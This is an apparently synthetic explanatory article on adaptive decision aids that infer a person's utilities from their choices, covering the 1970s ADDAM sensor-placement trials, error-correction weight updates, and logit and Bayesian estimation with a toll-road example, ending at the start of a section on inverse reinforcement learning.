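# Adaptive decision aids that learn a person's utilities from choices

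## What an adaptive decision aid does

An adaptive decision aid is a computer program that records a person's decisions, estimates from them how much the person values the possible results, and recommends actions based on those values. Engineers built early versions in the 1970s for military operators who had to make many similar decisions quickly. *An Outline of Decision Making* (Leal, 1981) describes the technique as a form of pattern recognition in which a program monitors an operator's choices, models the operator's strategy, and uses that model to help the operator through feedback on a display.

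An adaptive decision aid learns what to recommend from each person's choices, unlike aids with a fixed goal. An ordinary route planner recommends the fastest road to everyone, but an adaptive one may send two drivers down different roads on the same morning because they have chosen differently in the past.

### The basic terms, with a driver as the example

Suppose a driver often travels between the same two towns and chooses each time between a free road and a toll road that costs 6 pounds and saves 15 minutes. The driver is the decision maker, the person whose choices the aid observes and whom it advises. Taking the toll road is an action, and arriving 15 minutes earlier with 6 pounds less is an outcome.

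A utility is a number that says how much the decision maker values an outcome relative to others, and a value function is the rule that gives every outcome its utility. For this driver, the rule can be simple. Let v be the value of a minute in pounds. The toll road is then worth 15v − 6 pounds more than the free road, which is positive only when v is above 0.40. If the driver pays the toll, that suggests they value a minute at more than 40 pence, and if they refuse, that suggests they value it at less. A single choice is not conclusive, because the driver may have misread the sign or missed the turning.

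In an adaptive aid, utilities are numbers that account for the driver's choices, not amounts of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once largely agreed that a quest for pleasure drove people's decisions. After Irving Fisher (1892) and Vilfredo Pareto (1909) criticised that view, preference became important as a concept for explaining and predicting choices. The aid relies on this later idea, as it has no access to what the driver feels.

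Most real decisions also involve chance. If the toll road saves 15 minutes with probability 0.8 but only 5 minutes with probability 0.2, because of occasional jams, the aid needs the expected utility of taking it: the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an action a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

Here that gives 0.8(15v − 6) + 0.2(5v − 6), or 13v − 6, which moves the dividing line from 40 pence a minute to about 46. The same payment now implies a different range for v, so an aid has to record what the driver knew about the traffic as well as which road the driver took.

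The last term is the decision policy, the rule that links a person's situations to their actions, whatever the reasons for it. "Pay whenever the toll is below 45 pence per minute saved" and "pay on Mondays" are both decision policies. A value function and probabilities produce a policy if the person always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but many policies don't come from such a calculation.

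### Observing, predicting, correcting, recommending

Before each trip, the aid stores the toll and the likely time saving, and uses its current estimate of v to predict the driver's choice. If it starts with an estimate of 0.30, a saving of fifteen minutes is worth 4.50 pounds. This is less than the toll, so the aid predicts that the driver will take the free road. If the driver pays the toll instead, the aid raises its estimate for the next trip, perhaps to 0.45.

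On the next trip, the toll road costs 5 pounds and saves 10 minutes. At 0.45 pounds per minute, that time is worth 4.50 pounds, so the aid predicts that the driver will take the free road. The driver does, and the estimate needs no correction. Later, the toll drops to 4 pounds for a saving of 12 minutes. That time is worth 5.40 pounds, 1.40 more than the toll, so the aid can now recommend paying if its predictions have been accurate enough.

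Steeb, Chen and Freedy (1977), in *Adaptive Estimation of Information Values in Continuous Decision Making*, proposed a gradual handover along these lines. Their program would begin by observing passively, start to recommend once its predictions reached a minimum standard, and finally make decisions itself, though the operator could override them. It would keep updating its estimates throughout. From the second stage onwards, however, the operator has seen the program's advice, so the program is no longer learning from unaided choices (choices made without seeing a recommendation), as it did at first.

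### Where the idea came from

Steeb and colleagues traced the method to Slagle's 1971 observation that maximising expected utility involves a linear evaluation function, which multiplies each utility by a probability and adds up the results. If the probabilities are known, the utilities are the weights in that sum, and a program can learn them from a person's choices. Pattern-recognition engineers already had procedures for adjusting such weights after each mistake. Freedy, Weisbrod and Weltman soon applied the suggestion to a simulated intelligence-gathering task. Perceptronics, a company in Woodland Hills, California, did much of the later work with money from American military research agencies.

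*Adaptive Computer Aiding in Dynamic Decision Processes* (Freedy and Weltman, 1974) described a research programme in which a computer would learn a decision maker's "value structure" while the person worked. Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues (1974) reported a first trial under the same main title, and Davis, Weisbrod and colleagues (1975) reported a larger one with twelve men from naval reserve units. Both trials used ADDAM, the Adaptive Dynamic Decision Aiding Mechanism, whose users placed sensors to track a simulated fishing fleet. Steeb and colleagues applied the approach to remotely piloted vehicles. *Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive Computerized Training System (ACTS)* (Knerr and Nawrocki, 1978) described a system that applied it to teaching. Leal explained that ACTS modelled how a student searched for a fault in an electronic circuit and compared the result with a model of an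 expert to find where the student needed more training.

### Three ways of obtaining utilities

Decision analysts had been measuring utilities long before anyone tried to learn them this way, and Davis and colleagues set out the alternatives.

One way to learn a person's utilities is for an analyst to ask them to put a number on each outcome. When outcomes have several features, the analyst can ask about each feature separately and combine the answers. The driver would have to say what a quarter of an hour is worth.

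An aid can also infer utilities from gambles. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* contains a worked example from health research. A respondent compares living in a state of ill health with a gamble between full health and death, and gives the chance of full health at which the two seem equally good. If that chance is 0.8, the state's utility is 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

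The third method is to observe real or realistic simulated decisions and fit utilities to them. Davis and colleagues compared the three methods as follows.

| | Asking directly | Gambles and games | Watching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without words | No | No | Yes |
| Number of outcomes | Unlimited | Low (two) | Unlimited |
| Training the decision maker needs first | Moderate | Extensive | None |
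| Speed | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Needs a skilled analyst | Yes | Yes | No |
| Validated against real-world behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| Utilities in common units | After weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Utilities can be combined | After analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to changes in values | No | No | Yes |

Watching a person's choices does at least as well as asking questions in every row of the table. Some of its advantages are large, especially for someone with a job to do. Steeb and colleagues pointed out that asking people about their values or about hypothetical lotteries interrupts the task. People may also be unable to describe their preferences accurately, and their answers about imaginary cases may not apply to real ones. An aid that learns from the person's work avoids the interruption and can keep revising its estimates when nobody has time for another interview. Still, Steeb and colleagues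 accepted that the older methods are accurate and reliable in many circumstances.

The builders of ADDAM also drew up this comparison as a list of positive attributes, and it leaves out an analyst's ability to ask questions. An analyst can ask whether the driver would pay 80 pence a minute, while an aid that only watches has to wait until such a toll turns up. In the row on validation, the term means only that the program checks its predictions against what people do.

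The other two methods also cannot supply an agreed true answer to check against. *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model* includes a review of the evidence from health research, where different methods have produced different values and there is little agreement about which method is most appropriate.

### Predicting a choice and knowing what the chooser values

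Suppose the driver pays the toll to avoid the lorries on the free road, not to save time. An estimate of 45 pence a minute may still predict every trip correctly on these two roads. Then a second toll road opens, faster than the first but crowded with lorries. The aid makes a bad recommendation to take it, because the program had learned the driver's decision policy on the old roads but had the wrong value function.

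Davis and colleagues warned that we can't say the utilities in ADDAM cause a person's behaviour, because they are derived from the person's choices through a decision model. The utilities can, however, characterise that behaviour. *Preferences as fairness judgments* compares the fitted value function in a strictly behaviourist account of choice to a physics formula for the path of a falling leaf. The function is a regularity for predicting choices, just as the formula predicts the leaf's path without implying that the leaf wants to land where it does. The same kind of fit is possible for very simple animals, as in the experimental paper *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*.

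A regularity of this sort is enough for forecasting traffic, but advice requires more, because a recommendation to pay presupposes that paying serves something the driver cares about. This difference matters most where the aid has no record of past choices. Steeb and colleagues expected recommendations to improve speed and consistency in recurring situations, but cautioned that the advice could be inappropriate in completely new ones.

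### What "stable" can mean

Reports on adaptive aids often treat stable utilities as a sign of success. "Stable" can describe the aid's estimates, the person's choices or the person's values, and it is easy to confuse the three.

Estimates are stable when new choices no longer change them much. ADDAM did well by this standard. In a case that Davis and colleagues called typical, it had made most of the adjustment for one kind of sensor after five decision cycles.

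Choices are consistent when a single value function fits them all. A driver who pays 6 pounds to save 15 minutes but refuses to pay 3 pounds to save 10 is inconsistent if only time and money matter, because the payment requires v to be above 0.40 and the refusal requires it to be below 0.30. Economists' general test of consistency is the General Axiom of Revealed Preference. A shopper who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B has ranked A at least as high as B, and a chain of such purchases can establish the same ranking indirectly. The shopper breaks the axiom by also buying B when A would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem, which appears in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a well-behaved utility function can account for a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy the axiom.

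Values are lasting when the driver who would pay 45 pence for a minute this month would also pay it next year.

An aid's estimates can settle even when a person's choices are inconsistent. Suppose that the toll for saving 15 minutes varies evenly between 3 and 9 pounds, and that the driver decides whether to pay by tossing a coin each morning. An aid that averages over a long record could settle near 40 pence a minute, the middle of the range, though the driver paid 8 pounds yesterday and refused to pay 4 today. This is less likely with a program that makes a full-sized correction after every mistake, because random choices would keep its estimate moving. Davis and colleagues relied on this when they treated small adjustments as evidence that an operator was behaving consistently. But small adjustments are evidence only about the choices that came up. If the toll is always 6 pounds for 15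 minutes and the driver always pays, an estimate of 45 pence a minute will never move, whether the driver's true figure is 45 pence or 2 pounds.

Showing that the estimates capture lasting values is harder still. Each man in the 1975 trial had four 90-minute sessions, too little to show whether his values would last into the following year. It is also uncertain whose values the estimates described. Davis and colleagues told the men which general strategy to follow when placing sensors, but let them decide, among other things, which probabilities counted as low or high. The estimates could therefore have reflected the instructions just as well as anything the men themselves cared about.

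Research on risk preference, a person's appetite for risk, suggests how hard it is to establish that values last. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures from 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 for tasks in which people choose between options. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade and found little stability in the experimental measures.

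Low figures like these could come from a noisy measure, which gives different answers on different days even when the person's values haven't changed. Noise should be less of a problem for an aid that uses hundreds of choices in one familiar task than for a short experiment. But even a settled estimate doesn't show whether the driver's values will last. Finding that out requires choices spread over a much longer time.

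## Learning utilities by correcting wrong predictions

ADDAM, the system used in the 1974 and 1975 trials, ran on a minicomputer with 24 kilobytes of memory. The part that learned utilities did little more than multiply, add and compare, and it adjusted them only when it predicted a choice wrongly.

### The operator's task

The operator had to track a trawler and an iceberg in a stretch of ocean, which the program divided into a 5 by 5 grid of squares. Before each round of decisions, each object either stayed still or moved one square north, south, east or west. The trawler sometimes put out its net. The operator could not see any of this directly and had to place sensors in squares and read their responses.

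Better sensors cost more. In 1974 Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues offered six kinds:

| Sensor | Responds to | False-alarm rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trawler 1 | Trawler | 10% | 4 |
| Trawler 2 | Trawler | 20% | 2 |
| Net | Trawler with its net out | 20% | 2 |
| Iceberg | Iceberg | 20% | 2 |
| Everything | Any object, and identifies it | 5% | 8 |
| Something | Any object, without identifying it | 30% | 1 |

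Sensors could give false alarms but never missed an object. The operator had an unlimited supply of sensors but could put only one in each square, and the program cleared the grid after every round. By 1975 Davis and colleagues had extended the list to eight sensors, priced in dollars. An iceberg sensor with a 10% false-alarm rate cost $2.50, and one with a 30% rate cost $1.25.

After reading the responses, the operator reported where the objects seemed to be. A teletype then printed an "intelligence report" with the probability of finding each object in each square in the next round. In one example, the iceberg had a 48% chance of being in square A1 and a 25% chance of being in each of B1 and A2. The operator used the report to choose a sensor, or no sensor, for each of the 25 squares.

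The probabilities were better than those a real operator would get, because the program calculated them from the same rules that moved the objects. These rules included the effects of the weather, the time of day and the phase of the moon, which the program did not show the operator. However, the calculation started from the positions in the operator's report, so if the operator had mistaken a false alarm for the iceberg, the probabilities were precise but based on the wrong position.

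### What the program recorded

In every round, the program stored the type and location of each sensor the operator placed, the sensors it had predicted, and any change it made to its utilities. It also had the printed probabilities the operator had seen.

The program did not learn from every choice. In a pilot study, Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues required a position report after every round. Operators who had been following a string of false alarms had to guess, and the next set of probabilities depended on the guess. In the full trial, an operator who lost an object could leave it out of the report. The program then printed no probabilities for that object and stopped adjusting the utilities while the operator searched.

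In the 1975 version, an operator in search mode could cover the whole grid with everything sensors for $175, at $7 each. If the program had learned from this, it would have sharply raised the utilities of everything sensors, although the operator was using them only because they had no probabilities to go by.

### How the program valued a sensor

For each sensor k and each square L, the program calculated an expected utility. The 1974 and 1975 reports use the same formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

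EU(k, L) = Σ Q × M × [p × U⁺ − (1 − p) × f × U⁺ + (1 − p) × (1 − f) × U⁻] − C.

The sum runs over the three types of object: iceberg, trawler and net. The symbols mean the following:

- p is the probability that the object is in the square, taken from the printed report.
- f is the sensor's false-alarm rate, and C is its cost.
- U⁺ is the utility to the operator of a response that the object is present, and U⁻ is the utility of a response that it is absent.
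- M is 1 if the sensor can detect that type of object and 0 if it can't.
- Q is 0 if p is zero and 1 otherwise.

Inside the brackets, the first product covers a correct detection, the second a false alarm and the third a correct all-clear. The formula has no product for a missed object because the sensors never missed one. Davis and colleagues reasoned that an operator looking at a positive response can't tell whether it is true, so they used the same utility, U⁺, for correct detections and false alarms, and subtracted it for false alarms.

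Square B1 has a 25% chance of containing an iceberg. For the iceberg sensor in the table, the program multiplies U⁺ by 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.10, and U⁻ by 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.60. If both utilities are 4, the sensor's expected utility is 0.4 + 2.4 − 2, or 0.80. For the something sensor, the two multipliers are 0.025 and 0.525. If its utilities are 2 and 3, its expected utility is 0.05 + 1.575 − 1, or about 0.63. Placing no sensor has no cost or benefit, so its expected utility is zero. The program therefore predicts an iceberg sensor in B1.

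The 1975 version deliberately gave the same information different utilities depending on which sensor delivered it. It kept a separate U⁺ and U⁻ for every object that each sensor could detect, 28 utilities in all. These utilities measured what information from a particular sensor was worth to the operator, and were not directly connected to the value of finding a trawler.

The learned utilities also reflected whatever the formula left out. For example, the formula allowed for a sensor's true false-alarm rate, but an operator might have believed that the rate was much higher. That operator would use the sensor less, and the program would then lower the utilities of the sensor's information. According to Davis and colleagues, the estimates also reflected the known cost of the sensor and the rewards and penalties for reporting positions correctly.

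### Correcting a wrong prediction

The program worked out the best sensor for every square and compared its predictions with the sensors the operator placed. If they agreed, it changed nothing. If they differed, it raised the utilities of the sensor the operator had chosen and lowered those of the sensor it had predicted.

According to Steeb and colleagues, the program changed each utility by a step size, d, times the number that multiplied that utility in the prediction. Suppose the operator puts a something sensor in B1 instead of the predicted iceberg sensor, and d is 0.5. The something sensor's utilities rise by 0.5 × 0.025 and 0.5 × 0.525, to about 2.01 and 3.26. The iceberg sensor's fall by 0.5 × 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.60, to 3.95 and 3.70. The expected utilities are now about 0.76 for the something sensor and 0.62 for the iceberg sensor, so the program would predict this choice correctly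 next time.

(Steeb and colleagues printed the plus and minus signs the other way round, which would make each mistake more likely to recur. Kraiss (1980), in *Decision Making and Problem Solving with Computer Assistance*, gives them correctly.)

Most of the change in this example goes to U⁻, because the iceberg is probably not in the square. Davis and colleagues saw the same pattern in the record of one operator, who used the trawler sensor only where a trawler was unlikely. The program made its larger adjustments to the utility of learning that no trawler was there.

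Corrections became rarer with practice. In the case Davis and colleagues called typical, every placement of a trawler sensor led to a correction at first, but later only about one in ten did. Unlike an ordinary pattern classifier, the program never stopped training, because its designers wanted it to follow changes in the operator's behaviour.

Once trained, ADDAM used the same calculation to give advice. It listed the sensor with the highest expected utility for each square where placing it was better than placing nothing, and the operator went down the list accepting, rejecting or changing each suggestion.

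### Why the pilot's estimates swung back and forth

The Q in the formula fixes a problem with the pilot study's version, which didn't have it. Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues found that version's predictions very erratic because of squares where an object could not be.

One strategy in the pilot called for an iceberg sensor wherever the chance of an iceberg was between 2% and 20%. Both of the sensor's utilities started at 1. For a square with a 10% chance, the sensor's expected utility without Q is then −0.08U⁺ + 0.72U⁻ − 2 = −1.36, so the program predicts no sensor, but the operator places one. With a step size of 1, the program predicts this square correctly after three corrections, when U⁺ is 0.76, U⁻ is 3.16 and the expected utility is 0.21.

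In a square with no chance of an iceberg, the same utilities give −0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 3.16 − 2, or about 0.38. This is higher than in the square where the operator wanted the sensor, so the program predicts iceberg sensors in all such squares. In the sample report, 22 of the 25 squares had no chance of an iceberg. If the program corrects for each of them, U⁻ falls from 3.16 to about −14, and the program stops predicting iceberg sensors anywhere. The operator keeps using them, so the corrections push U⁻ up again, and the cycle repeats. Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues described this pattern in the pilot, where each cycle took several rounds.

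Some utilities fit this strategy, but they are hard to find. Without Q, the formula's output changes smoothly with probability, while the operator treats a 2% chance and a zero chance quite differently. For example, if U⁺ is 10, U⁻ must be between about 4.80 and 5.00 for the program to predict a sensor at 2% and none at zero.

Q fixes this by removing an object from the sum when its probability is zero. The value of an iceberg sensor in an empty square is then minus its cost, so the program predicts no sensor there and has nothing to correct. In later tests, the repaired and trained program predicted the strategy's choices more than nine times out of ten.

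### One set of weights for all the options

Keeping separate utilities for every sensor made ADDAM slow to adapt. Each correction changed the utilities of only two sensors, and each new sensor added more utilities to learn. Steeb and colleagues found this cumbersome when there were many possible actions or when conditions changed quickly.

Steeb and colleagues took a solution from Felson, whose 1975 program predicted whether stocks would do better or worse than the market. The program described every stock by the same attributes and learned one weight for each attribute. With five attributes, its error rate fell from almost 50% to about 20% within roughly 15 to 25 trials. Steeb and colleagues proposed to learn from a person's choices in the same way that Felson's program learned from what the market did.

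In their version, x is the list of an option's attributes and w is the list of attribute weights. The program multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the person will choose the option with the highest total. After a wrong prediction, it changes the weights:

w′ = w + d(x_chosen − x_predicted).

The program raises the weight of an attribute if the chosen option had more of it than the predicted one, and lowers the weight if the chosen option had less. When the person chooses from three or more options, the program can compare the chosen one with each of the others, so it may make several corrections from a single choice. A Perceptronics report, *Knowledgeable Opponent Models for Enemy Submarine Tactics in Training Simulators* (1978), lists speed among the advantages of this method, because the program adjusts all the weights that the options share after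 each mistake.

In the toll-road example, the free road takes 35 minutes and costs nothing, so its attributes are (35, 0). The toll road takes 20 minutes and costs 6 pounds, so its attributes are (20, 6). Suppose the weights start at −0.2 per minute and −1 per pound, d is 0.01, and the driver always takes the toll road.

At first the free road scores 35 × −0.2, or −7, and the toll road scores −4 − 6, or −10. The program predicts the free road, but the person chooses the toll road. The toll road's values minus the free road's are (−15, 6), so the correction adds −0.15 to the first weight and 0.06 to the second.

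| | Weight of a minute | Weight of a pound | Free road | Toll road | Prediction | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.20 | −1.00 | −7.00 | −10.00 | Free | 0.20 |
| After one correction | −0.35 | −0.94 | −12.25 | −12.64 | Free | 0.37 |
| After two corrections | −0.50 | −0.88 | −17.50 | −15.28 | Toll | 0.57 |

The last column, v, is the first weight divided by the second. Only this ratio affects the predictions, because doubling both weights would not change the ranking of the two roads.

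After two corrections, the prediction is right and the estimate stays at 57 pence, although the driver's choices show only that v is above 0.40. The estimate also depends on the starting weights and the step size. With a step of 0.005, the program would have made three corrections and stopped at about 47 pence.

The method also depends on having the right attributes. Steeb and colleagues thought this choice probably mattered more than the form of the model. They wanted attributes that were easy to measure, independent of one another and meaningful to the operator, and that together accounted for as much of the operator's behaviour as possible. Adding the attributes up assumes that enough of one can always make up for a lack of another. That seems reasonable when a driver is trading minutes against pounds, but not when the driver refuses to use toll roads on principle.

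### The answer depends on the units

The aid's estimate depends on whether it measures the toll in pounds or pence, even though the driver's choices don't. The following table repeats the example in different units, with the same step of 0.01 and starting weights always equivalent to 20 pence a minute.

| Units | Corrections until the prediction is right | Final estimate of v |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and pounds | 2 | 0.57 |
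| Hours and pounds | 9 | 0.44 |
| Minutes and pence | 1 | Negative |

In pence, the toll is 600 instead of 6. The first correction adds 0.01 × 600, or 6, to the toll's weight, raising it from −0.01 to 5.99. The program now predicts the toll road correctly, but only because it gives a positive weight to spending money. If a third road was as fast as the toll road and cost twice as much, the program would recommend it.

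Measuring the toll in pence instead of pounds makes the number a hundred times larger, so the correction to its weight is also a hundred times larger. But the weight should be a hundred times smaller, because a penny is worth a hundredth of a pound. The correction is therefore 10,000 times as large relative to the weight.

*Knowledgeable Opponent Models* describes a partial solution, which is to put every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 where more is always better. This makes the original units irrelevant, but the designer still has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for. Suppose the time scale covers 0 to 60 minutes, the money scale covers 0 to 10 pounds, and the step size is 1. The program then stops at an estimate of about 45 pence a minute. If the money scale covers 0 to 20 pounds instead, it stops at just over 40 pence. Both estimates fit the driver's choice, and the driver's behaviour gives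 no reason to prefer either scale.

### Three ways to set the step size

Steeb and colleagues considered three rules for choosing d.

The fixed rule uses the same d every time. It is simple, but one correction may not fix the mistake, as in the toll-road example.

The absolute rule sets d to the smallest whole number large enough to correct the mistake at once. The program finds it by dividing the error, which is how far the predicted option scored above the chosen one, by the sum of the squared differences between their attributes. In the first toll-road prediction, the error is 3 and the sum is 15² + 6², or 261. The result is about 0.0115, so d is 1. That is far too large for attributes measured in minutes and pounds. The weights become −15.2 and 5, and the program again favours spending money. Whole numbers work better when the attributes are small. On the scales of 60 minutes and 10 pounds,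 the rule sets d to 8 and gives an estimate of 45 pence in one step.

The fractional rule multiplies that same quotient, 0.0115 here, by a constant λ between 0 and 2. With λ at 1, the two roads tie and the estimate is exactly 40 pence. With λ at 1.5, the correction is 50% larger and the estimate is about 51 pence. With λ below 1, the program needs more than one correction.

The absolute rule normally learns fastest. In an example that Steeb and colleagues drew, it predicted correctly after four observations, while the fixed rule took five.

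### When the corrections come to an end

All three rules eventually stop making mistakes if some set of weights can reproduce every choice. Steeb and colleagues took this result from Nilsson's 1965 book on learning machines, which calls the condition linear separability. Kraiss reproduced one of Nilsson's examples, in which a program sorts eight patterns of zeros and ones into two groups. Using the fixed rule with a step of 1, the program finds weights that sort all eight correctly after 29 pattern presentations and 13 corrections.

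People don't always meet this condition. If a driver pays 6 pounds on Monday and refuses the same offer on Tuesday, no single set of weights can reproduce both choices. Kraiss noted that some error then always remains and that a designer can end the training once the error is small enough, but ADDAM had no such end point.

A single mistaken choice can distort the learned weights, by an amount that depends on the update rule. For example, the program might have reached the weights −0.50 and −0.88, which value a minute at 57 pence. One morning the toll is 2 pounds for the same saving of 15 minutes, but the driver misses the turning and ends up on the free road. If the program treats this as a deliberate choice, it implies that the driver values a minute at less than about 13 pence.

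| Rule | Estimate of v after the missed turning |
|---|---|
| Fixed, d = 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Fractional, λ = 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Fractional, λ = 1.5 | Negative |
| Absolute | Negative |

Steeb and colleagues expected inconsistent choices to affect the absolute rule most, because it makes large corrections, and expected the other two rules to average them out. The example supports this expectation for the fixed rule. The fractional rule averages out inconsistencies only if λ is small. Its corrections grow with the size of the error, so the largest ones follow the choices that look most out of character, which are often the ones most likely to be slips. With λ at 1.5, the program ends up with a positive weight for travel time. None of the three rules includes an error model, which would let the program treat a very surprising choice as a probable mistake.

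Convergence doesn't guarantee sensible weights either. The inconsistent driver pays 6 pounds to save 15 minutes but refuses to pay 3 pounds to save 10. Weights of 0.35 for each minute of travel and 1 for each pound spent predict both choices correctly, but they describe someone who likes long journeys and high tolls. Every set of weights that fits both choices has this fault. If these two choices keep coming up, the fixed rule will eventually settle on such weights, unless the designer prevents the weights from changing sign.

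Conversely, the program can fail to fit sensible choices. In the sample intelligence report, the iceberg was almost certainly in A1, B1 or A2. Since sensors never miss, an operator could put iceberg sensors in A1 and B1 only and save the price of a third. If neither responded, the iceberg would almost certainly be in A2. But B1 and A2 had identical probabilities, and ADDAM's formula evaluated each square separately, so it always gave the same prediction for both and would be wrong about one of them whatever the utilities. Davis and colleagues took large, continuing adjustments as a sign of erratic behaviour, but here they would come from a formula that leaves out what a sensor in one square can reveal about another.

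## Estimating utilities when people make errors

The correction rules of the 1970s treated every choice as deliberate, even when a driver had missed a turning. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in only about 75–85% of risky choices. An aid can allow for this inconsistency by calculating how probable each choice would be under different utilities, instead of looking for utilities that reproduce every choice.

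### Random utility and the logit rule

A random utility model adds an error to the utility of each option:

U_i = V_i + ε_i.

V_i depends on the person's values. It is 15v − 6 for the toll road and zero for the free road. The person takes the option with the highest V_i + ε_i. The error ε_i changes from one occasion to the next, so the same driver can choose differently on two identical mornings.

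The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Let D be the value of the toll road minus the value of the free road, and suppose the error on the toll road is x. The driver pays if the error on the free road is less than x + D, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + D)/σ)). Averaging over all possible x gives

P(toll) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)).

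With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(V_i/σ) / Σ exp(V_j/σ).

The Gumbel distribution is popular partly because it gives a simple formula. It is also close to a normal distribution, although Chen and Liu note that its heavier tails allow for more out-of-character choices.

The error scale, σ, has the same units as the utilities, here pounds. It sets how much more valuable one option must be before the person reliably chooses it.

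| Error scale σ | Chance of taking the better road if it is worth £1 more | If it is worth £3 more |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 88% | 99.8% |
| £1 | 73% | 95% |
| £5 | 55% | 65% |

As σ approaches zero, the person always chooses the better option. As σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Doubling both σ and all the utilities doesn't change the probabilities, so the designer has to fix a unit. In the toll-road example, one pound always has a value of 1.

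The errors Chen and Liu have in mind are lapses of attention, changes of mood and misread questions, but economists often use the same formula for people who make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in this tradition ε stands for things the person knows and the observer doesn't. For example, the driver may take the free road on some mornings to drop a child at school. Both readings give the same probabilities for a single choice, but advice that overrides the driver's choice helps only if that choice was a slip.

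### From choices to probabilities

Suppose the aid considers only two values for a minute saved, 30 pence and 60 pence, and gives each a probability of 0.5 before seeing any choices. These starting probabilities are the prior. The error scale is 1 pound, and paying a toll of 6 pounds saves 15 minutes.

| | v = 0.30 | v = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the toll road minus the free road | −£1.50 | £3.00 |
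| Chance that the driver pays | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the driver takes the free road | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Posterior after the driver pays once | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Posterior after the driver then takes the free road | 0.77 | 0.23 |

To get the 0.84, the aid multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed choice and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

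0.5 × 0.953 / (0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.182) = 0.84.

This posterior becomes the prior for the next trip. In general, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed choices under a given set of utilities. If the errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices.

After one payment and one refusal, the aid leans towards the driver valuing a minute at 30 pence rather than 60. If the value is 30 pence, the payment was a mistake costing 1.50 pounds. If it is 60 pence, the refusal was a mistake costing 3 pounds, and the smaller mistake is more likely. The order of the two choices doesn't affect the aid's posterior, but it can change the estimates that the correction rules give.

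The posterior also shows how much the choices leave open. Suppose the driver pays the same toll on ten trips in a row. The correction rule in the earlier example stopped at 57 pence, with no sign of how uncertain that figure was. The logit rule gives these probabilities of ten payments:

| Value of a minute | Chance of ten payments in a row |
|---|---|
| £0.45 | 2% |
| £0.60 | 62% |
| £1.00 | 99.9% |
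| £2.00 | Almost 100% |

The record is strong evidence against 45 pence, because a driver with that value would take the free road on about a third of trips. It hardly distinguishes 1 pound from 2 pounds, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities is almost the same as in the prior.

The prior also keeps the estimate of v finite. Maximum likelihood, a common alternative, drops the prior and picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. For this driver, the likelihood keeps rising as v rises, so no finite v maximizes it. Chen and Liu run into a similar problem when one utility function fits every choice, because the best-fitting σ then falls towards zero. They prevent this by setting a minimum σ.

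### How this changes the correction rule

Maximum likelihood leads to a rule much like the one that Steeb and colleagues used. A program that climbs towards the maximum likelihood one choice at a time uses

w′ = w + d(x_chosen − x_average),

where x_average, which takes the place of x_predicted, is the average of all the options' attributes, each weighted by its logit probability. (The step size d absorbs the error scale.)

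At the starting weights in the earlier example, the toll road is worth 3 pounds less than the free road. With an error scale of 1, the logit probability of paying is 5%, so when the driver pays, the new rule makes 95% of the old correction. At the weights where the old rule stopped, the probability of paying is 90%. If the driver pays again, the old rule changes nothing, but the new rule still makes 10% of a full correction, because even a correctly predicted choice to pay is mild evidence for a higher value of time.

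### Estimating how erratic the person is

The calculations so far used a known error scale. The aid usually has to estimate the scale as well as the utilities, because the same choices can come from a careful person with one set of utilities or an erratic person with another.

If σ for the driver who paid once and then refused could be either 1 pound or 5 pounds, with equal prior probabilities, there are four possible combinations of v and σ. The driver's contradictory choices raise the probability that σ is 5 pounds to 0.71, because such choices are more likely from an erratic driver. The two combinations in which a minute is worth 60 pence have a total probability of 0.41, compared with the 0.23 that the aid calculated when it was sure of σ, because the choices are now weaker evidence about v.

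In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) extend this idea to several kinds of imperfection in language models playing economic games. Besides the error scale, they estimate a tendency to repeat the last action, a rate of completely random lapses, and how far ahead the player plans. An aid could use the same method to weigh the possibility that a driver takes the toll road out of habit. However, several explanations may fit the choices equally well, which makes the posterior for the values wider. Abels and colleagues also repeated some scenarios ten times, because repeated choices help to show how much of the variation is noise.

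### When one choice leads to another

Many decisions matter mainly because of what they make possible later. Suppose the driver can cross a bridge for 1 pound at the first junction. The bridge saves no time, but it leads to a motorway where another 4 pounds saves 15 minutes. On its own, crossing the bridge looks like a waste of a pound, however much the driver values time.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates utilities from sequences like this. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns to choose actions that maximise a total reward, and the inverse problem is to find the reward from the actions. "Reward" here plays the role of utility. The value of taking action a in situation s is

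Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum is the average value of the situations s′ that might follow, and β is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

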